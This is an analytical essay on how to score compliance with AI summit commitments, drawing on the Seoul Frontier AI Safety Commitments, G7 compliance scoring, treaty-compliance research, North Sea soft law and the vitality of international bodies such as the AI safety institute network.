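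A more lenient assessor could object that the Toronto analysts don't always apply their own tests this strictly. One of the 20 Kananaskis commitments reiterates the leaders' commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East, although "peace" is one of the manual's examples of a goal that is usually too vague. Another, which closely resembles the third clause in the table, is to foster a common understanding of transnational repression (governments' harassment of people abroad), raise awareness of it and promote accountability. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report a score of +0.13, or 56%, for the second commitment. Canada, Britain, the United States and the EU got +1, while France, Germany and Italy got −1.

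By that precedent, the clause on shared understanding could count as a commitment. But the G7 promise concerned a narrower problem and gave the analysts more to look for. Almost every government has probably done something to foster shared understanding of AI, and a single conference might be enough for a +1. The whole declaration would then get a high score because of one sentence that almost any government could honour, so "undefined" is the more informative result.

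The companies' separate promises at New Delhi need their own score. A promise to publish findings on how people use AI systems identifies who must act, and anyone can check whether the findings were published. Unless the companies set a different date, the manual's usual period would give them until the Geneva summit to keep their promises.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies' promises at Seoul are far easier to score than the New Delhi Declaration. On 21 May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined them.

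The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Besides undertaking to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, the signatories made eight numbered promises:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before release.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable.
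3. Explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
6. Assign responsibilities and sufficient resources within the company.
7. Be open about how they are carrying out these promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information too sensitive to justify the benefit to society.
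8. Explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in checking their models and frameworks.

Separately, the signatories affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and protecting unreleased models from theft.

The promise to publish a safety framework passes all five tests. It specifies one action and a date, the signatories "undertake" to do it, and they bind themselves. The simplest scoring rule gives +1 to each signatory that has published one and −1 to each that has not.

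The most useful count is in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It lists twelve signatories with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are borderline. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

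Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, reach the same numbers and say that eight of the 20 signatories did not keep their commitment. The average is (12 − 8) / 20 = +0.20, or 60%. Because no signatory scores 0 under this rule, 60% is also the share that kept the commitment.

METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and still counted twelve in December. Zhang and colleagues also used the December figure in their June 2026 paper. Some of the eight may have published since then. Mistral signed a newer pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety, in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), but that doesn't fulfil the old one.

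### Late and thin frameworks

A stricter rule would give a 0 instead of a +1 to frameworks that came out after the deadline or left out important parts of what the companies had promised. With 20 signatories, each such change lowers the result by 2.5 percentage points.

Late publication could lower the result considerably, because many companies published at the last moment. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several came out in the days around the Paris summit. If seven of the twelve had missed the deadline, the result would fall from 60% to 42.5%. This assumption is deliberately harsh, so the true figure should be higher. An assessor would need each framework's publication date and would have to decide whether the deadline was the first or last day of the summit.

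It is easier to measure how thin the frameworks are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs new safeguards. Nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had them for halting its development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

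The next table shows how different rules change the score. All of the rules use METR's lists, and only the row on lateness also uses publication dates.

| Scoring rule | +1 | 0 | −1 | Average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any published safety framework earns +1 | 12 | 0 | 8 | +0.20 | 60% |
| The same, for the original 16 signatories only | 10 | 0 | 6 | +0.25 | 62.5% |
| The same as the first row, but IBM and Samsung get 0 instead of −1 | 12 | 2 | 6 | +0.30 | 65% |
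| Frameworks without capability thresholds get 0 | 9 | 3 | 8 | +0.05 | 52.5% |
| Frameworks get +1 only if they have thresholds and both kinds of halting condition | 6 | 6 | 8 | −0.10 | 45% |
| Seven frameworks are late and get 0 (hypothetical) | 5 | 7 | 8 | −0.15 | 42.5% |

These rules are all defensible, and they give results from 42.5% to 65%. Excluding the companies without a framework as missing data would give 100%, but that isn't defensible, because those companies promised to publish one and have not done so.

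The rule on capability thresholds may be too harsh on some companies. The Seoul text lets companies define their thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the promise. To settle this, an assessor would have to read the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, the three companies without capability thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve frameworks and found that vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. Outsiders can therefore score publication of the frameworks more confidently than any other part of the Seoul promises, though it is far from the most important part.

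### Which promises to score

The choice of commitments can affect a score as much as the scoring rule can. At Kananaskis, the ten commitments with the best results averaged 93%, and the other ten averaged 68%. An analyst who had time for only ten could have reported an average anywhere from 68% to 93%, depending on which ten they chose. Nobody knows how the G7 did on the 128 commitments the analysts left out.

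The Seoul promises show the same effect. The score is 60% if an assessor counts only whether signatories published a framework. On METR's figures, nine of the 20 signatories (45%) set thresholds in their frameworks, and eight (40%) said when they would halt development. Averaging the three results gives 48%. Adding promises about private conduct, such as protecting models from theft, would make the score more complete but much less certain.

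If an AI summit produces few real commitments, it is best to score all of them. If there are too many to score, the assessor can at least fix the selection rule before looking at the evidence, or draw the sample at random. The Toronto group doesn't sample at random, because it wants to cover the main themes. Drawing at random within each theme would cover the themes and keep the selection random.

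### Deadlines and promises that take years

Scores can change considerably within a few months. The Kananaskis average rose from 75% in the interim report, which covered the period up to 28 December 2025, to 80% by June. The score for the commitment on securing data and communications rose from 63% to 88%, while the score for the commitment on peace in the Middle East fell from 94% to 81%.

The Toronto group normally measures from one summit to the next, which works well for an annual meeting like the G7. AI summits are less regular. The companies that signed at Seoul had less than nine months before Paris, and the four that joined late had three days, while anyone who made a promise at New Delhi has 16 months until Geneva. An assessor can compare two AI summits more fairly by giving both the same amount of time, say a year, except where a promise has its own deadline.

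Some promises have no clear deadline. In 2009 the G20 leaders agreed to phase out fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term", which the Toronto analysts took to mean five or six years. Until 2014, they accepted fairly slow progress. After that, a country got +1 only if it had finished or was about to. An AI summit's promise to act "in due course" would need a similar interpretation.

Promises that take several years raise the further problem of how much a government should have done by the end of the first. Suppose a government promises to double a $1 billion fund for AI research within six years. The Global Governance Program's manual contains three different answers:

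- Dividing the increase into equal steps requires about $1.17 billion in the first year.
- Steady percentage growth requires only about $1.12 billion, because the yearly increases get larger over time.
- Under the most flexible approach, the government complies if it has made some progress and can still reach the goal, whatever path it takes.

A government that spent $1.14 billion would fall short under the first rule but comply with the other two. The flexible approach best reflects how budgets work, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because a government can promise to do nearly everything in the final year. Steady growth is a reasonable default for money. For an action that cannot be divided, such as passing a law, intermediate steps make more sense, such as publishing a draft by the end of the first year.

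A company can also go back on a pledge after the deadline. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and, according to Zhang and colleagues, dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if safety measures were inadequate. This doesn't change Anthropic's score for publishing on time. But under the rule that requires both kinds of halting condition, its score would fall from +1 to 0, and the overall result would fall from 45% to 42.5%.

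The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic cited the difficulty of acting alone when others do not. But the same text includes the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep within its thresholds, and explaining why a company dropped a promise is different from keeping it. An assessor also has to say which version of Anthropic's policy they scored, because METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions since February 2026.

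### Who does the scoring

The G7 scores come from volunteers who are independent of the governments they score. They use only public evidence and publish their reasoning, which ran to 671 pages for the Kananaskis summit. Anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the evidence for it and send in corrections.

One weakness of the manual is that it gives governments' own press releases priority over international organisations and the news media. This is meant to capture information before anyone else has interpreted it, but governments use press releases to advertise their achievements and rarely mention what they have failed to do. A country that announces a lot may therefore score better than one that does the same amount quietly. The same would apply to AI companies, some of which publish far more than others.

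Different scorers can reach different verdicts on the same pledge. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 original signatories had fallen short at the deadline set in Seoul, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Meta, xAI and Mistral, although METR lists Meta and xAI as having published frameworks. The verdicts differ because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project required a company to meet every part of the pledge.

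Neither group is a completely detached observer. The Midas Project campaigns for companies to keep their word. METR helped Anthropic develop the first policy of this kind in 2023, though it states that listing a policy is not an endorsement. Their involvement is a good reason to check a score against one from somebody with different interests, but it doesn't make their findings wrong.

A finer scale can show differences that three grades hide, though it would still require judgement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score companies on an earlier set of American pledges, and their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. An average across such a wide range would describe few of the companies.

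It would be sensible for two people to score each AI summit promise separately, using a rule they published beforehand, and to list the cases where they disagreed. They should also publish the number of +1s, 0s and −1s next to the percentage. For the Seoul promise on publication, those numbers would be 12, 0 and 8, with a note that IBM and Samsung could reasonably have received a 0.

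## What a high compliance score can hide

Governments or companies that promise only what they already do can score 100% for compliance and change nothing. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1990s, mostly over treaties, and their work suggests three checks on any score:

- **Depth:** how far did the promise require each party to depart from what it would have done without it?
- **Selection:** did the agreement change those who signed, or did it attract parties that already meant to comply?
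- **Baseline:** what would have happened if the summit had never taken place?

### Easy promises and good records

The debate about depth began when Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally tend to keep their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. Officials follow an agreed rule because reconsidering it every time takes a lot of effort, and a government that helped to negotiate a treaty has usually made sure the terms are acceptable to it. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody could prove this tendency. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

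They traced most apparent breaches to three causes:

- **Ambiguity:** treaty language often leaves room for honest disagreement about what it forbids.
- **Lack of capacity:** four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise.
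- **Time:** a treaty may require social and economic changes that take years, so a snapshot taken early on can mislead.

If this is right, the remedy for poor compliance is clearer wording, technical help and more openness. Punishment has little to do with it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but doubted the explanation given for it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can likewise choose commitments that are easy to keep, and they rarely spend years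 negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

Kirton reports research suggesting that G8 leaders could raise or lower the chance of compliance through the phrases they put in a commitment. Leaders can therefore improve a summit's compliance score through drafting alone.

The link between the depth of an agreement and the punishment needed to enforce it comes from a model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if they cut their tariffs, but either can gain more for a while by cheating. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The agreement survives only if each country expects the other to retaliate against cheating for long enough to wipe out the gain. In the worked example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation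 cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

Downs and colleagues then looked for deep agreements without enforcement and found few. The first American-Soviet agreement to limit strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second reduced launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Countries made substantial cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals, but mostly before they ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, governments agreed to deeper rules in the 1990s and made the penalties for breaking them faster and nearly automatic.

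The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit Downs and colleagues' argument less neatly, because they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Their only reply was that the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway. Their best evidence against the optimists is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which was ambitious and widely broken, in ways that ambiguous wording and lack of capacity explain poorly. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American ones came closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size.

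Eight signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments did not publish a safety framework. Unclear wording and lack of capacity are poor explanations for this, since the promise was clear and an AI developer can easily write such a document. A simpler explanation is that missing the deadline had few consequences for them.

But the tariff model does not fit every promise made at an AI summit. If two AI safety institutes agree on a common format for test results, neither gains by using a different one, so full compliance would not be suspicious. A company's promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain is much closer to the tariff case, because a company that stops may fall behind one that continues. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause.

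Shallow promises remain common. More than 130 countries had submitted new climate pledges by 27 March 2026, most of them with targets for 2035. Yet these pledges do not imply faster annual emissions cuts than the previous pledges for 2030, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026). The G7 Research Group counted only five commitments on AI among the 195 that G20 leaders made in Johannesburg in November 2025, and it considered most of the five unambitious, so even a 95% compliance score on them would not prove much.

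### The Toronto ambition adjustment

Measuring depth properly requires an estimate of what each party would have done anyway. The Toronto researchers instead judge a promise mainly by its verb, a shortcut that Kirton added to the Global Governance Program's manual in March 2026. Promises to do more than before, with verbs such as "adopt", "build" or "enhance", count as ambitious. Promises to do no more than before, with verbs such as "continue", "sustain" or "support", count as unambitious, as do promises of weak actions such as monitoring a problem or attending a meeting. The analysts then halve the compliance scores of unambitious promises.

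Kirton tried this on the interim scores for the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, which averaged 75%. Twelve of the 20 commitments were ambitious and averaged 78%. The other eight averaged 35% after halving. Weighting the two groups by size gives:

0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 35% ≈ 61%

This is a reasonable way to mark down easy promises, but the manual then mistakenly treats the halved score of 35% as the members' actual compliance with the unambitious commitments, and calls it perhaps paradoxical that they kept the ambitious ones so much better. If the twelve ambitious commitments average 78% and all 20 average 75%, the other eight must average about 70%. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives a score for every commitment, and sorting these by the manual's verbs puts the eight at 71%. The real gap between the groups is therefore about 7 points,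 and the other 36 come from the halving.

The 7-point gap between ambitious and unambitious commitments comes from one commitment, the roadmap for a critical minerals market, which scored 25%. Without it, the unambitious commitments average 78%, the same as the ambitious ones.

| Kananaskis commitments | Interim, December 2025 | Final, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ambitious | 78% | 84% |
| 8 unambitious, before halving | 71% | 74% |
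| 8 unambitious, after halving | 35% | 37% |
| All 20, unadjusted | 75% | 80% |
| All 20, adjusted | 61% | 65% |

The final column shows the later scores from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, sorted the same way. The manual also gives figures for the 1996 G7 summit in Lyon, where twelve ambitious commitments averaged 78% and nine unambitious ones averaged 60%, apparently without any halving. At both summits, governments kept the ambitious commitments at least as well as the others.

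That seems to conflict with Downs and colleagues, who would expect deeper promises to be harder to keep, but the verb in a commitment is a poor guide to its depth. No G7 member fully developed a roadmap, though doing so counts as unambitious. "Taking actions" to support biological diversity counts as ambitious, and every member had a full score for it by June.

The two AI commitments from Kananaskis show how much a compliance score can depend on one word. The promise to adopt AI for energy systems keeps its interim score of 81%, while the score for the promise to sustain investment in AI for smaller businesses falls from 75% to 38%. It is far from obvious that the first promise required so much more than the second.

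The size of the discount is also arbitrary. The interim result would be 54% if unambitious promises counted for a quarter of their score and 68% if they counted for three-quarters. Anyone who uses the adjustment should publish the unadjusted score beside it and never present a discounted score as a compliance rate.

The manual has another shortcut that may suit AI summits better. It ranks promises in ascending order of ambition:

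1. The promise specifies neither an action nor a result.
2. It specifies an action, such as publishing a safety framework.
3. It specifies a result, such as keeping severe risks below a threshold.
4. It specifies both.

This at least separates a promise to write a document from a promise to make a model safer. But a company could promise both an action and a result that it had already achieved. To measure depth, an assessor still has to find out what each signatory was doing before it signed.

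### Whether signing constrains or screens

A promise that would require most countries to change a great deal can require little change from the countries that sign it. Political scientists have studied this problem closely in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept Article VIII agree, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than other countries in similar economic conditions. She took this as evidence that the legal commitment constrained them.

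*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) used data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to examine whether signing an IMF commitment not to restrict payments changed countries' behavior or merely identified those that would have complied anyway. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76%. But the IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions, so a gap would have appeared even if signing had no effect.

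The timing supported this suspicion. Among countries that later signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% in the four years before signing. After accounting for economic conditions, their behaviour in those years was indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. Restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing.

Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Only the sick would take it, so comparing them with the healthy afterwards would reveal little about the drug's effect. Doctors solve this by assigning patients at random, which can't be done with countries and treaties.

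Statistical controls can account only for measured differences. A government's belief in free-market policies might lead it both to sign and not to restrict payments, but no data set records that belief directly. Von Stein therefore used a model that estimates the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together and allows for hidden causes that affect both. The largest estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points, and she concluded that signing by itself did little to constrain governments.

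Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that treaties screen, and argued that a serious commitment should. If breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, only governments that expect to comply will want to sign. But a treaty can also constrain the governments that sign it. When circumstances change, a government that has staked its reputation will try harder to avoid restrictions than one that has not.

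They also argue that the early improvement could be an effect of the treaty, since a government might remove its restrictions because it wants to sign. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and answered that a government worried about its reputation would be unlikely to slip back soon after signing, and that the IMF pressed governments to reform before they signed. Her answer is plausible, but the dates of reform and signing alone cannot show why a government acted.

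The statistical part of the reply is stronger. Simmons and Hopkins showed that von Stein had changed several things at once, including how the model handled time. When they kept her other choices and removed only the correction for hidden causes, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction rose from 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27 therefore had little to do with selection.

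They then matched signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies, similar trade policies and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 43 points. They found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signings, and the matching could not rule out hidden differences between the countries.

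| Comparison of signatories with non-signatories | Difference in restrictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 50 |
| Simmons, allowing for economic conditions | up to 27 |
| von Stein, also allowing for hidden causes | up to 13 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, comparing matched countries | 24 |

These estimates do not all cover the same countries at the same time, so the table is only a rough comparison. Still, the careful estimates range from about a quarter to a little over half of the raw difference. The treaty probably did constrain governments, but simply comparing signatories with non-signatories would greatly exaggerate its effect.

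The effect at an AI summit is probably weaker. Article VIII is legally binding, and a country that has accepted it cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. No summit declaration has either feature. Signing one also requires very little, so it screens out few of those who do not intend to act. The New Delhi Declaration had 92 signatories and no scorable commitments, and it screened out almost nobody.

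The Seoul pledges did not attract only companies that would comply, since 40% of the signatories did not keep the most basic promise. Some of the others may well have complied even without the pledge. Magic and Nvidia, for example, joined just before the Paris deadline, and both had published frameworks by March 2025. It is hard to believe that either company started work only after signing. They may still have written their frameworks because of the pledge, perhaps so that they could sign it, but their +1 scores are not evidence of that.

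An assessor of an AI summit can do a modest version of this research by recording what each company was doing a year before it signed and comparing the signatories with a few similar companies that did not sign. If 10 of 20 signatories were already doing what they promised, and the number rises to 12 while the comparable non-signers do not change, two is a better estimate of the summit's effect than 12. Hosts may also worsen the selection bias by inviting companies they expect to say yes, so the assessor should record the invitation list too.

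### Putting a number on the baseline

Researchers who study environmental agreements have a formula that builds the baseline into the score. Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and Arild Underdal set it out in 2003 in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, which takes its name from the cities where the approach developed:

effectiveness = (actual − baseline) / (ideal − baseline)

"Actual" is what happened, "baseline" is what would have happened without the agreement, and "ideal" is the best result the parties could have reached together. A score of 0 means the agreement made no difference, 1 means it achieved everything it could have, and a negative score means it made things worse.

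The safety frameworks are a simple example. Twelve of the 20 signatories published one, and the ideal, on the narrowest view, was for all 20 to do so. If only three would have published without the Seoul summit, the score is (12 − 3) / (20 − 3) = 9/17, or 0.53. If eight would have, it is (12 − 8) / (20 − 8) = 4/12, or 0.33. Both baselines are assumptions, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit.

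| Assumed number that would have published anyway | Score if the ideal is 20 | Score if the ideal is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row matches the 60% compliance score, so anyone who presents that score as the summit's effect is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that no company would have published a framework without the summit. The last column shows the result if five more developers should also have signed and published.

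Downs and colleagues suggest two crude baselines. The first is the situation at the time of signing, and the second is a continuation of the trend before it. If three companies had published in the eight months before Seoul, for instance, the first baseline would be three. The second would add about three more by the Paris deadline, for a total of about six, and the score would fall to 0.43. Neither baseline allows for a trend that would have sped up anyway, perhaps because models were becoming more dangerous or governments were preparing laws.

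Oran Young, a political scientist who has long studied environmental agreements, raised objections to the formula in a 2003 commentary. Nobody can observe the baseline or the ideal, and experts may reasonably disagree about both. A score with two decimal places can make such guesses look like measurements. The formula also does not establish causation. It attributes the whole difference between the actual result and the baseline to the agreement, so the summit gets credit for anything the baseline leaves out, such as a new law or pressure from investors.

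The ideal can be at least as troublesome as the baseline. Twenty published frameworks are worth having only if frameworks make AI safer. Chayes and Chayes note that the whale population crashed because the international whaling convention's quotas were too high, even though its members fully complied with them. An assessor who took compliance with the quotas as the ideal would have given the convention a perfect score. For AI, a stricter ideal would be 20 frameworks with both risk thresholds and conditions for halting a model's development and release. Only six had all of these in December 2025, so even with a baseline of zero the score would be 6/20, or 0.30.

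Despite these faults, the formula helps expose assumptions. Two people who disagree about Seoul can each enter their own baseline and see how much of the disagreement remains. The score is best reported as a range, such as 0.33 to 0.53, with the assumptions behind each end. The summit probably did little if the score is near zero even under the plausible baseline most favorable to it, while the case for an effect is much stronger if the score stays high under an unfavorable baseline.

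### When soft law changes behaviour

None of these checks shows that voluntary agreements are useless. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why governments often have good reasons to prefer them. An agreement can be soft because it is not legally binding, because its wording is imprecise, or because no outside body can interpret and enforce it. Each kind of softness makes agreement easier, especially when governments guard their independence or do not yet understand the problem. Governments can try out a rule, learn from it and tighten it later.

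Both reasons apply to AI, where the technology changes quickly and the United States rejects global governance. Chayes and Chayes similarly defend starting with modest obligations and raising them as experience grows. But that defence works only if somebody raises them, and the obligations got weaker from Seoul to New Delhi.

Kal Raustiala argued in *Compliance and Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) that a demanding rule can change behaviour even if many parties fall short of it, as when drivers who promised to stay below 30 slow from 60 to 40. Governments also tend to be cautious about legally binding promises, so a voluntary target can be more ambitious and may do more good than an undemanding treaty that everyone keeps.

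*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006), by Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad, includes a similar case from the North Sea. Ministers from the surrounding countries began holding conferences in Bremen in 1984, and their declarations were not legally binding. In London in 1987 they agreed to cut the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. They set a similar target for dangerous substances carried by rivers. In The Hague in 1990 they listed about three dozen substances to cut by half, with a 70% cut for the worst, including mercury and lead. They also agreed to stop burning waste at sea.

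The results were mixed but substantial. Countries stopped burning waste at sea in 1991. Most roughly met the target for phosphorus, but nitrogen fell by only about a quarter, largely because so much of it comes from farms. On the Toronto scale, many countries would get partial scores for nitrogen. Yet cutting such a hard-to-control pollutant by about 25% may well be a bigger achievement than getting full marks for continuing an existing programme.

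The declarations did not achieve all this alone. The European Community adopted binding laws on urban waste water and farm nitrates in 1991, and a binding convention on the north-east Atlantic followed in 1992. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad found that ambitious soft law can put pressure on reluctant governments when they negotiate binding rules. This works best when the issue is politically prominent and there is reasonable agreement on the risks and remedies. They also found that soft law made ambitious targets easier to agree, mainly because it was more flexible about who took part and which sectors it covered. Binding law was generally better for putting targets into practice, though voluntary bodies can also set up serious checks and reviews.

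| What helped in the North Sea | How AI summits compare |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets with a deadline | Seoul set a deadline for safety frameworks; the New Delhi Declaration has no measurable targets |
| A small group of countries with a shared problem | The Seoul leaders' text had 11 signatories; New Delhi's has 92 |
| Reasonable agreement on the risks and remedies | Bletchley's signatories agreed on the risks; there has been less agreement on the remedies |
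| Regular official reports on progress | No official list of past pledges and their results; METR and other outsiders keep track of some |
| Binding law that took over some of the targets | California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks |

AI summits have most of the features that make soft law easy to agree on, but few of those that helped it change behaviour in the North Sea. The Seoul company pledges come closest, because they had a limited group of signatories, a deadline and an action that outsiders could check. California's law also resembles the European laws of 1991, although its similarity to the pledges does not prove that they inspired it. The most obvious missing feature is official reporting, which would take little effort and would not require a treaty.

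The comparison has limits. Nitrogen is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, and the North Sea governments could regulate the farms and factories responsible, whereas most governments at an AI summit have no leading AI developer within their borders. Even so, an assessor should avoid rewarding cautious promises. If Geneva produces a demanding target for 2030 and the signatories get halfway, it may deserve a better verdict than a summit where everyone kept a promise to continue what they were already doing.

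## Judging the institutions a summit leaves behind

The North Sea declarations worked partly because officials kept reporting on progress between conferences. AI summits leave this kind of work to a few bodies, and one good body may matter more than any pledge. A company's promise about testing suits the models that exist when the company makes it, whereas a body with staff can write new tests as models change. Such a body can also sustain an informal agreement, as the IMF did with the Rambouillet agreement on floating exchange rates.

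But organisations often outlive their usefulness, so it proves little that a summit's offspring still has a website and an annual meeting.

### Living, dead and zombie organisations

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured how often this happens among 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all meant to promote free trade among their members. For each year, she used a standard yearbook to check whether each organisation was active. She also checked whether its members traded as much as a model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and shared borders, languages and colonial history.

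- An organisation was **dead** if the yearbook left it out or marked it inactive.
- It was a **zombie** if it was still active but its members traded less than the model predicted.
- It was **alive** if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted.

An organisation that kept meeting counted as a zombie if, for example, its members managed $9 billion of trade when the model predicted $10 billion. Around 52% of the sample were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and around 10% were dead, so about 42% of the organisations still operating (38 out of 90) were zombies.

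Gray argues that organisations stay alive when they can attract good staff and let them act. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the hardship pay American diplomats receive in the secretariat's host city as a proxy. Organisations in cities with higher hardship pay were more likely to be zombies, and those whose staff had real independence were more likely to be alive. These are correlations, and trade depends on far more than a secretariat, so the baseline problem applies too.

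Her percentages don't transfer directly to AI. She studied bodies with offices, budgets and permanent employees, and she notes that some kinds of cooperation need no bureaucracy. AI also has no equivalent of the trade model for estimating how much output to expect.

A zombie institution, one that still meets but produces little, can also recover. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) describes the body that Western European governments set up in 1948 to run the Marshall Plan. When the American money ran out in the 1950s, the body kept meeting but produced less and less. Because the meetings continued, its members had a place to negotiate a new purpose, and in 1961 it became the OECD, the rich countries' economic policy organisation. Gray therefore warns against closing a stagnant body too quickly. She also warns against assuming that a busy one is effective.

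### Five tests

The tests below start with the easiest to check. A body that fails the first will seldom pass the others.

1. **Does it have a mandate, staff and money?** The minimum is a written purpose, somebody whose job it is, and funding for the coming year.
2. **Does it produce work?** The work should match the mandate, and the best comparison is with the body's own earlier pace, since a scientific panel and a grant-maker have different rhythms.
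3. **Does anyone use that work?** Downloads and praise are weak evidence. A regulator who cites a guide, or a company that changes a test because of it, is much stronger.
4. **Has it survived a change of government?** The change has to be in a country that pays for the body or whose departure would cripple it.
5. **Would it survive the end of the summits?** This is a forecast, but an assessor can find out who calls the meetings and who pays for them.

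The last two tests matter because outside shocks are a leading reason international organisations cease to exist, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016. A body that has worked only under friendly governments has not yet faced such a shock.

### The network of safety institutes

The network grew out of the Seoul summit and started in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

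It passes the first test mainly through its members, whose resources vary greatly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the British institute's funding at about £100 million up to 2030. The American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff. The British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked the power to regulate companies. The summits deserve only part of the credit for these institutes, because Britain announced the taskforce in April 2023, half a year before Bletchley, and it later became the British institute.

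The network produces work, though slowly. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by Britain's AI Security Institute, the guide explains how to choose tests, keep results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and keep proper records. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France published shorter pieces on questions the network has not settled, such as how much evaluators should disclose.

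One guide in twenty months is a modest output. In that time, the most capable models have started working as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

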